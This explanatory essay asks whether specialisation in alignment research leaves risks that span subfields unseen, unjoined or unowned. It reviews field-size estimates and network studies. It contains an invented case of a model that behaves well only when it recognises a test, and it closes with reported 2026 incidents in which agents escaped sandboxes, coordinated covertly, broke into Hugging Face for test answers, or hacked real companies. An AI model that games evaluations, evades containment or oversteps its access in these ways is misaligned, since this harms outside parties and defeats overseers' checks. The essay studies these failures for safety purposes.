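# Can a fragmented alignment research community see risks that span its subfields?

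## What are the subfields, and when does a risk span them?

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as intended and to keep their failures from causing serious harm. Many researchers call the field AI safety. It is small and young but already specialised. One person studies the inner workings of a language model, another tests its behaviour, a third protects it from theft and a fourth drafts the rules for releasing it. All four may work on the same model without needing to read one another's papers.

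Those jobs correspond to the field's main specialties: interpretability, evaluations, security and governance. AI ethics, which studies bias and other harms already under way, is a largely separate community. Dividing the work this way lets each group develop deep expertise, but it may also leave some dangers unaddressed, either because no group notices them or because every group does and none is responsible for them.

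### The four specialties

Modern AI models are neural networks, made up of billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right. Engineers design the training but do not choose what the network learns from it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that interpretability researchers study what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, while other methods only observe its outputs. Early studies of image-recognition networks, for example, showed that the first layers respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. In networks trained on text, researchers found single units that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Researchers get stronger findings by changing an internal signal and checking whether the behaviour changes with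 it. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, at start-ups such as Goodfire and in university groups. They publish at machine-learning conferences but also on their own websites, and the survey colours its citations to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators work from the outside, giving the model tasks and recording what it does. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can find a security hole in a program, and others measure inclination, such as whether it will leave alone a password it shouldn't use. The result is usually a score and a judgement on whether that score is cause for alarm. Evaluators work at independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, at the British government's AI Security Institute and inside the AI companies. Many of their findings appear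 in the documents that companies release alongside a new model.

People who work in AI security protect models from attack, and protect everyone else from attacks made with AI. Protecting a model includes protecting its training data, the surrounding systems and above all its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Security people produce threat analyses, which set out who might attack, by what route, and which defence would stop them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, AI companies' own analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Security people work in company security departments, specialist start-ups and government agencies. They publish at security conferences, but often late or not at all, because describing a vulnerability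 before it is fixed helps attackers. A finding can therefore, for good reason, be well known in this subfield and unknown in the other three.

Governance is the work of writing, studying and advising on the laws, standards and company rules that determine how AI is developed and used. GovAI, a governance research institute, spent 2025 studying topics such as which AI capabilities experts think would actually raise biological risks, and what data governments need to track AI's economic effects. Government bodies asked it for help, as did AI companies writing their safety policies. Governance researchers work at institutes, in ministries and regulators, and on the policy teams of AI companies. They write policy papers, law-review articles and many memos that are never made public. Many of the practices they study are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published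 or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

Some of these products reach regulators more easily than others. A rule about releasing a model needs to refer to something definite, such as a test score, so regulators tend to receive the score without the circumstances that produced it. An unexplained signal inside a model has no obvious place in such a rule.

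### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most usable public estimate of the field's size. It estimates that in September 2025 the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, mostly governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated 300 and 100, so the technical side doubled while the non-technical side grew fivefold. The analysis puts annual growth at about 21% for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. If those rates held, the same method would have given a total of nearly 1,400 by September 2026.

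The analyst gave each organisation on each list one label, and the number of entries under each label roughly indicates the size of that specialty.

| Label | Organisations | Full-time equivalents | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
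| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50) |

About 360 technical people fall outside the first three rows, under labels such as "LLM safety" (work on large language models) or "misc technical AI safety research". The four specialties are therefore a simplification, and many researchers would not place themselves in any one of them. The security figure is the least reliable, because most of the people who guard model weights presumably work in the security departments of AI companies, and under this method all 40 of Anthropic's technical staff count as interpretability. The British institute appears twice, with 50 people under evaluations and 25 under governance, so at least one organization covers two specialties.

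The total is probably too low. The analyst found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. The Berkeley center had about 18 technical staff, but the list gave 10. The analyst accepted the main point. The list also overcounts in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on the relevant questions.

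In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, tried to produce a better count by finding every organisation in the field and estimating its headcount and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes the difficulties but leaves the totals for a formal report by MATS. Some people hold senior or advisory posts at several organisations and are counted at each, while others who work on the field, including the contractor, are in no organisation's headcount. One organisation that supports young researchers devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to climate, global health and other causes.

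Other figures differ mainly because they use different definitions of the field. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The 2025 lists have about 110 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together, well below the capacity of such a flight. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, some 2% of all AI research, under a definition wide enough to include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The narrower count of one or two thousand people is a better guide to gaps between specialties. A community that size is small enough that a few dozen well-placed people could in principle connect all of it.

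### What makes a risk cross-cutting

A cross-cutting risk is a failure that people can recognise or prevent only by combining the knowledge or powers of two or more subfields. Suppose an engineer leaves a server full of model weights open to the internet. The risk is serious because the consequences could reach everyone, and people who work on governance would take an interest. But it is not cross-cutting, because a competent security team can find and fix the mistake alone.

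The definition treats knowledge and powers separately because different people hold them. For example, a researcher may understand a danger but have no say in whether the model is sold, and the regulator who could stop the sale may have no way to see the danger.

The idea of a risk that spans subfields can become too broad, because with hindsight almost any accident can look like a failure to connect two departments. By a stricter test, the gap between two groups mattered if one had information at the time that would have changed what the other did. Better contact would not have helped if nobody had that information.

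A field can fail on a cross-cutting risk in three ways. The risk may be *unseen*, meaning no specialty has noticed any part of it. It may be *unjoined*, meaning several people each see a part but nobody puts the parts together. Or it may be *unowned*, meaning people see the whole risk but no person, team or body is responsible for acting on it. These failures need different remedies. An unseen risk needs new research or better instruments, an unjoined one needs contact between people who together already know enough, and an unowned one needs somebody with the duty and authority to act.

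The three kinds of risk also differ in how easy they are to study. Unjoined and unowned risks leave traces, such as two reports that never cite each other or a warning with no reply. An unseen risk leaves no trace until it does harm or somebody discovers it, so any tally of past failures will undercount unseen risks.

### A model that recognises its tests

In an invented case, a company has built a model that carries out programming tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether it will misuse an administrator's password left within its reach. The evaluator runs 500 tests, and the model leaves the password alone in 498 of them, a pass rate of 99.6%.

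What the evaluator does not know is that the model recognises 475 of the 500 as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. In the 25 that it takes for real work, it uses the password 8% of the time, which comes to two failures:

pass rate = (0.95 × 1.00) + (0.05 × 0.92) = 0.996

Once customers have the model, none of its tasks look like tests, and it takes the password in 8% of them, twenty times the rate in testing. Nobody could tell this from the test score alone, because a model that took the password in 0.4% of tasks everywhere would get the same score.

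Meanwhile, an interpretability researcher studying the same model for another purpose has noticed an internal signal that is strong on some prompts and absent on others. The researcher doesn't know what it means and makes a note of it. The regulator requires such models to pass at least 99% of the tests, and sees that this one did. Nobody has made a mistake by the standards of their own job. The score is accurate, the signal is real, and the model has met the rule.

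Suppose the evaluator and the researcher compare records. The signal was present in 475 tests and absent in 25, and both failures were among the 25. If the signal were unrelated to the failures, the chance of this would be about one in 400. But two failures are thin evidence, and the signal might track something else, such as the length of the prompt. So they rerun the tests with the signal suppressed, then again with an unrelated signal suppressed as a check. If failures rise from two towards 40 in the first rerun and stay at about two in the second, they have established together what neither could have alone, that the original score largely measured how well the model spots a test.

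The risk in this story was unjoined, but small changes would make it unseen or unowned. It would have been unseen if no researcher had ever recorded the model's internal signals and the evaluator had attributed the two failures to noise. In the unowned version, the evaluator and the researcher run the joint experiment and circulate an alarming memo, but the evaluator's contract ended with the score, the researcher has no vote on releases, and the regulator's rule mentions a pass rate, which the model achieved. Everyone agrees that somebody should act, but nobody does, and the model goes on sale. The customers suffer the same harm in all three versions.

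The numbers in the story are made up, but Bengio and colleagues did report in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The joint experiment is less certain to work than it sounds in the story, because Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question whether present interpretability methods are good enough to deal with failures that behavioural tests miss.

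### Two expectations

People who worry about fragmentation expect specialisation to leave gaps. Each specialty trains its members to notice certain things and to pass on simplified results, so everyone else loses whatever the simplification leaves out. If they are right, then in many past failures, different groups should each have held part of the relevant information beforehand. People who move between groups should find problems that colleagues who stay in one group miss, and bodies set up to combine findings should have caught some problems.

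An opposing view is that researchers find gaps by specialising. In the invented case, there would have been nothing to connect if one person had not spent years learning to read a network's internal signals and another had not learned to build tests with a password left lying around. On this view, most missed risks were missed because nobody yet had a method for seeing them, and the remedy is deeper specialisation. Time is also scarce in a field of this size, and an interpretability researcher who spends a week learning export-control law loses a week of interpretability work. If this view is right, discoveries should follow the arrival of new specialist techniques, and the people who connect groups should mostly be passing on what a specialist had already published.

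The history of interpretability suggests that separation between subfields has both drawbacks and benefits. Barez and colleagues recount that language researchers and vision researchers both studied the insides of neural networks, sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated their work as separate lines of research. They converged under a common name only later. The separation seems wasteful, but both groups made real progress during it, and the field they formed could draw on both sets of methods.

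Whether the record favours depth or connection therefore depends largely on whether most failures involve risks that nobody saw or risks whose parts nobody put together. Unowned risks fit neither case, since a well-informed field with excellent specialists can still have a known danger that nobody is responsible for addressing.

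## How divided is the research community?

Nobody appears to have measured how much contact researchers in interpretability, evaluations, security and governance have with each other. The largest studies measure the division between AI safety and AI ethics, and they put interpretability and evaluations researchers in the same group. Safety and ethics researchers keep apart, though less than the headline numbers suggest. There is less evidence about divisions within safety, and most of it comes from older maps of the literature and the history of one subfield.

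### Measuring division

Most studies of this kind start from published papers because these list their authors and references. A co-authorship network links researchers who have written a paper together, while a citation study links each paper to the earlier papers it cites. Co-authorship is good evidence of close collaboration, but it misses people who read each other's work without writing together. Citations capture some of that reading, although an author may cite a paper to build on it, to dispute it or just to be polite.

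The simplest measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It means little on its own because it depends on the sizes of the groups. If 90% of a field's researchers are chemists and 10% are physicists, and they choose co-authors at random, 81% of pairs will be two chemists and 1% will be two physicists. Homophily will then be 82%, even though nobody prefers to work with their own group.

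To allow for this, researchers compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version in which any pattern is due to chance. One method leaves every link in place and shuffles the group labels, typically a thousand times. If homophily is much higher in the real network than in the shuffled ones, the groups keep apart more than chance would explain. Another method keeps each person's number of links but rewires them to random partners. This tests whether the network has an unusual shape, regardless of the groups.

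An example from biology shows why comparing citation rates with chance matters. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, studied biologists who use simulations in which many individual animals, people or cells follow simple rules. The mathematics is much the same for fish and tumour cells. Yet when ecologists cited another biology article in the collection, it was about ecology 83% of the time, and the equivalent figure for cancer researchers was 69%. Relative to chance, the cancer researchers were the more inward-looking group. If the subfield labels were shuffled at random, ecologists would still cite ecology 58% to 65% of the time, because half of the 7,285 biology articles were about ecology. The figure for cancer researchers, who had only 347 articles, would be 2% to 5%.

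Between 57% and 86% of the citations that each subfield received came from within it. Among authors with at least two articles in the three main subfields, 91% published in only one of them. Pugh and colleagues describe shuffled labels as a minimal baseline, and they could not tell whether this much separation is unusual or whether it had harmed anyone's research. Their figures are still useful for comparison, because they show that people who share a method can split into groups that mostly ignore each other while the science continues.

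AI research as a whole may have moved in the opposite direction. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares actual with expected citations among five AI subfields from 2000 to 2024. Most of the subfields cited themselves less over time, relative to expectation. In the subfield labelled "AI", the ratio of actual to expected self-citations fell from 2.0 to 0.4.

### Safety and ethics

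Roytburg and Miller (December 2025) wrote the most quoted study of the division between safety and ethics, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. From these, they kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all of each author's papers, and dropped those with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors.

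Their headline result is a homophily of 83.1%. They also report a rate for each group, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but there is a simple reason. A link between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' rates, while the overall figure includes it only once. For every 100 links between the groups, the two rates imply:

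safety–safety links = 100 × 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 277

ethics–ethics links = 100 × 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 214

overall homophily = (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

Every co-authorship link has two ends, and safety authors hold about 55.3% of the ends and ethics authors 44.7%. If the ends joined up at random, homophily would be 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51%. The real figure is far higher. Safety and ethics authors have about a third as many links with each other as they would if they picked co-authors without regard to field.

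However, the arithmetic works only if there are no other links, so Roytburg and Miller must have left out every link to a mixed author. The same calculation reproduces their overall figure in each of the other cases they report. Mixed authors, who had worked on both sides, made up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%. The 83.1% therefore describes collaboration only among people who had stayed on one side, although Roytburg and Miller present it as meaning that four out of five collaborations in the whole network stay within one field.

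The mixed label, by contrast, can make the community look less divided than it is. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper containing the longer phrase would presumably match both, and one such paper is enough to label its author mixed. Some of the 2,328 mixed authors probably worked in only one field and used a word common to both. In the biology study, where each article had exactly one label, 91% of authors stayed in one subfield, compared with 49% here. The looser labelling must explain part of that difference, and a recount with one label per paper would give a fairer comparison.

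Roytburg and Miller also measured distance, the number of co-authorship steps between two researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels, so the division does lengthen the path between the groups. But the figure was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, which means a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to safety researchers than to others in ethics. For pairs of safety researchers, it was 23.6%. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair shrank to one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

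One explanation is that ethics researchers form several communities. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), almost half of the ethics papers at two large machine-learning conferences concern privacy. Papers at the specialist ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability, topics that seldom appear at the machine-learning conferences. A computer scientist who develops privacy techniques and a lawyer who studies accountability may both count as ethics researchers yet share no co-authors.

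A more basic limitation is that the study doesn't separately measure links among the four specialties. Its safety keywords include "mechanistic interpretability", "red teaming" and "dangerous capabilities evaluation", so interpretability researchers and evaluators could have had no links with each other without affecting the 83.1% figure. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. Links between either group and governance therefore count as links between safety and ethics, but so do links to work on fairness, privacy and many other topics. The language model's instructions excluded papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. The corpus also excludes preprints and company reports, where evaluators and interpretability researchers often publish.

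### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller argue that the limited contact between safety and ethics is extremely fragile because it depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest routes between safety authors and ethics authors and found that 58.0% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people.

The null models make the 58% figure much less striking. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled so that they no longer meant anything, the top 1% still carried 52.9%, because a few prolific people with many collaborators lie on the shortest route between almost any two groups of authors in this network. The remaining five points are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are a small part of the total. When the links were rewired, the figure was 38.3%, so the network depends on its central people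 more than the number of links per person would predict. That dependence reflects how these researchers collaborate in general, and it would exist even if the two fields got along perfectly.

Roytburg and Miller then tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. The table shows the share of routes between the two fields that passed through the top 5% of authors.

| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
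|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

In the table, connectivity drops more slowly in the real network than in the null models, although they write that it drops much faster. After 200 people were removed, the share had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. They also point out that the top 1% carry no routes once 100 authors are gone, but the same happened in both null models. The measure is also a poor test of fragility, because it records how concentrated the routes are, and a network can lose its busiest people and still connect everybody by slightly longer routes.

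Their better evidence is the change in homophily. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, it rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of links that crossed between the fields fell from about 17% to 9%. Well-connected people do seem to account for more than their share of the direct contact between safety and ethics. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table gives that figure for 5% of authors.

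Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University studied safety research alone and reached a similar view of its central people. They picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners treat as the field's canon, and mapped the 1,815 authors and 363 institutions behind them. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Less than 10% had listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Most of these had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

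Both results are less informative than they look. Every paper links all of its authors to each other, so landmark papers with dozens of authors will connect a small sample almost automatically. The overlap between people with several affiliations and connectors, who lie on the shortest routes between other authors, is also partly built into the method. An author with only one paper in the sample can never be a connector, because that author's collaborators are already linked directly, and an author also needs at least two papers to have changed affiliation between them. The fair comparison would be with authors who had written as many papers without changing affiliation.

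The students also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution but were much less central than the leading universities, which suggests that the companies mostly work with their own people. Links between different types of institution were otherwise about as common as expected by chance.

When the students asked for comments, several critics objected to the sample. One thought 200 papers was very few, since fellowship programmes for young safety researchers had contributed to hundreds, including about 185 from MATS alone. Fellows in these programmes often have mentors at companies but list a university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another critic wanted the selection rule stated openly, because papers chosen from well-known reading lists will reflect the tastes of whoever compiled them.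 The students agreed that a larger and less selective corpus would be an important check.

The finding about companies has some independent support. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. They mention in a footnote that they found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, but give no figure. They add that experts constantly move between universities and companies, which a count of joint papers would not show. Employer may divide researchers as much as specialty does, since an evaluator at a company may well talk regularly with its interpretability team but never meet the evaluators at a university.

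### What researchers write about the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of papers, because researchers can collaborate without taking an interest in each other's fields and can take each other's arguments seriously without ever meeting. They assembled 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model graded each paper from one to four on how directly it dealt with the other field's positions (engagement) and how far it combined the concerns of both fields (integration).

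Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below three on both scales, and 95.4% of papers did. Of the remaining 163, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other field's positions. Another 32 confronted the other field's positions but didn't try to combine the two fields' concerns. Only 59 scored high on both scales, which they call critical bridging.

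They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a refusal cannot be identified from their grading. A paper on a faster way to find errors in a robot's controls would count as disengaged because its authors had no reason to bring up fairness. A more neutral figure is that 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field. Neither figure has a baseline. If someone graded ecology papers on how deeply they engage with epidemiologists' positions, it might well be normal for 95% to count as disengaged.

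The grades are fairly rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh graded 272 of the papers and compared their grades with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever it disagreed with them and changed some of their own grades, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher scores are less reassuring than they look, because the model's reasons could have influenced the changes.

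The study's most useful finding for the four specialties concerns robustness, the effort to make models withstand unusual or hostile inputs. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness methods. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would too, but none do, and neither do any of the 32 confrontational papers. A single annotator assigned the categories from titles and abstracts alone, so a few papers may be misclassified, but it would take many errors to reduce an expected 12 papers to zero.

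The bridging papers instead cluster around values. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers, and they typically apply a safety technique to the question of whose values a system should follow. Safety and ethics researchers have apparently found a common subject in what AI systems should value, but hardly any in robustness to attack, the topic in this collection closest to AI security. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see an opportunity here, because the two fields' safeguards can interfere with each other. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language made a model more biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that learning that is both robust and private is harder than learning that is only one of the two.

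### Older maps and reinvention

Two studies from 2022 examined safety research, and both found separate clusters. The field was much smaller then, so the studies are best read as history. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected articles from the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment researchers, and from a preprint server, where authors post papers before peer review. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used a program to sort the articles into five groups by similarity. They named the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

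Of today's four specialties, only governance had a group of its own. Governance and the more theoretical work tended to appear on the forum, while applied work tended to appear as preprints, so a reader who followed only one would have had a lopsided view of the field. But similar wording doesn't establish that researchers were in contact, and Kirchner and colleagues admit that the choice of five groups was partly subjective. The groups may not have been isolated from each other, since the paper's tables list Stuart Armstrong among the five most prolific authors in four of them.

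In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used citations instead of wording. Their map of science, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, groups papers into clusters according to who cites whom. Eight clusters, totaling 15,197 papers, contained a substantial amount of safety research. Three were mainly about robustness, two about interpretability and three about reward learning, which is research on getting machines to infer what people want. A further cluster held broader writing about the risks and future of AI, from philosophy to futurism. A map like this will always have separate clusters, because the method is designed to separate papers. Toner and Acharya report how big the clusters were and how fast they grew, but not how often papers in one cluster cited papers in another.

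They also found a cluster on language processing, some of which dealt with how neural networks represent language. They left it out because it was hard to say how much of it was interpretability. The most cited paper in the clusters they kept was about image recognition. So research on the insides of vision models and language models sat in different parts of the citation map.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the history of that split, which is the best-documented case of two groups of safety-relevant researchers working in parallel. Researchers in language processing had been publishing studies of the insides of language networks since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had their own popular workshop. Meanwhile, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI were studying networks that recognise images. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work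 from a popular technique that highlights the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. When the group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been pursuing similar goals there for five years.

Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, and often from outside machine learning, and joined the field because they believed that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many researchers in the older group did not know that the newer group existed, and popular guides for new researchers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward.

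As a result, researchers reinvented a good deal of earlier work. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies an internal signal from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had also already found problems with probes, which are small programs trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal numbers. By 2019 they had learned that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods are open to many of the same criticisms, and that researchers have been repeating the same debates.

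They write as members of the field they describe, and much of their evidence of friction comes from complaints on social media, so they cannot say how much work was wasted. They also credit the newcomers' work on language models with going beyond earlier studies in explaining how parts of a network act together, and with bringing in money, students and public interest. By 2024 the groups were converging. Speakers from the older group appeared at the newer group's meetings, and many of the older group's members had adopted the word "mechanistic", although the newcomers still rarely submitted to the specialist language-processing venues.

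Each group knew something that the other could have used, so this knowledge was unjoined in the sense used earlier. The known harms were duplicated effort and repeated mistakes, and Saphra and Wiegreffe do not describe any danger that went unnoticed as a result. Both groups would count as interpretability, so dividing the field by specialty would miss this split.

Research on evaluation also overlaps with research on reward models. When a company trains a language model, it often uses a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Evaluators use metrics to score answers after training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) contains a citation analysis of both fields, with about 10,000 citations a year for each. Papers on reward models mostly cited each other, while papers on metrics cited more widely. The analysis is approximate because it identified the fields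 by words such as "reward" and "metric". But it suggests that one field can draw on another's work more than the reverse, which a co-authorship network can't show because co-authorship is mutual.

### The study that would settle it

A study of the four specialties would be feasible now, because *Whose Safety?* already sorts safety papers into topics. It finds that work on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. A network that pools all six years, as the one for safety and ethics does, treats two rather different fields as one, so a new study should report results separately for each one- or two-year period.

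It should measure all six pairs of specialties, since a single homophily figure could conceal one missing connection among five healthy ones. Imagine a network of 1,000 links in which interpretability researchers hold 20% of the link ends and evaluators 15%. Chance would produce about

2 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 60

links between them. If there were only 20, the ratio of actual to expected links would be a third, roughly what the safety and ethics figures imply. A ratio close to one would mean that the specialty makes no difference to who works with whom. People who work in two specialties should stay in the count, as a group of their own, because leaving them out removes much of the contact that the study is looking for.

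The null model would need to account for shared employers, because colleagues at one company often appear together on papers with dozens of authors, whatever their specialties. To separate the effects of employer and specialty, the researchers could shuffle labels only among people at the same organisation. They should also run the procedure on a comparison field. If evaluators and interpretability researchers were no further apart than ecologists and epidemiologists, it would be hard to call alignment research unusually fragmented.

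Security and governance researchers leave much of their work unpublished, so a map based only on published papers would make both groups look more isolated than they are. Interviews, job histories, and records of who reviewed whose drafts would fill part of the gap. But even a complete map of contacts can't reveal risks that nobody has taken responsibility for.

The most direct test would track findings instead of people. Researchers could take fifty results from each of the four specialties, such as a newly discovered weakness in a widely used evaluation, and ask independent experts who in the other three should have changed their plans because of each result. They would then find out how many of those people had heard of the result six months later, and what they did about it.

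## What did the 2026 evaluation incidents show about gaps between subfields?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or systems outside the test. Their accounts are unusually specific about which team noticed what and when, so readers can check whether specialists failed to pass on what they knew. Several times, someone had information that others needed but didn't get. Those people were usually in different teams or organisations, and only sometimes in different subfields.

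In each test, an evaluator gave a model a target, often a fictional company, and asked it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model worked as an agent, taking hundreds of steps without human help, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Evaluators switched off the filters that stop commercial versions from hacking, to measure the most the model could do. People outside the test then depended on the sandbox to contain the model, and on somebody having checked that it would.

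### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in a shared internal service in the spring, and some then used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this three times before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, and the on-call staff advised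 that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service offline, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations restarted on 7 July. A day later, agents had internet access again and were building a new board. The worst of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

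The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This comes close to the strict test of a gap that matters, which is that one group had information that would have changed what another did. Specialisation explains only part of the gap, because the on-call responders had learned of the board eight days before their own leaders dealt with the outage. Better contact between alignment and security researchers might have changed the June decision to let the run continue, but it would not have recovered a message lost within incident response. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the categories of a safety incident or a security incident, and that recognising it can take alignment, safety, security and training specialists working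 together.

A second gap matches the division between specialties more closely. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had automated monitors reading its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but nobody had extended them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July and improved it with knowledge of what happened.

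OpenAI's remedies include rules on which teams must respond to such an incident, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. People paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules deal with a risk whose parts no one had connected and for which no one was responsible. The June responders had seen the behaviour, but apparently no rule obliged anyone to act on it.

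### Anthropic and its evaluation partner

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In one incident, the fictional target shared a name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and took user data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then recognised that the organisation was real and stopped.

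All three took place in test environments from Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI companies. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither firm knew until Anthropic's search. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some idea of how this could happen. Some of its tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, different experiments use different settings, and customers typically get results in 48 to 72 hours. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's set-up and assumptions. It also found that the test with the unlucky company name had affected several customers.

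Both parties to this misunderstanding were testing models for hacking ability, so they worked in the same subfield. They had no written agreement about the set-up and no check before the run, and they could have arranged either without reading another subfield's papers.

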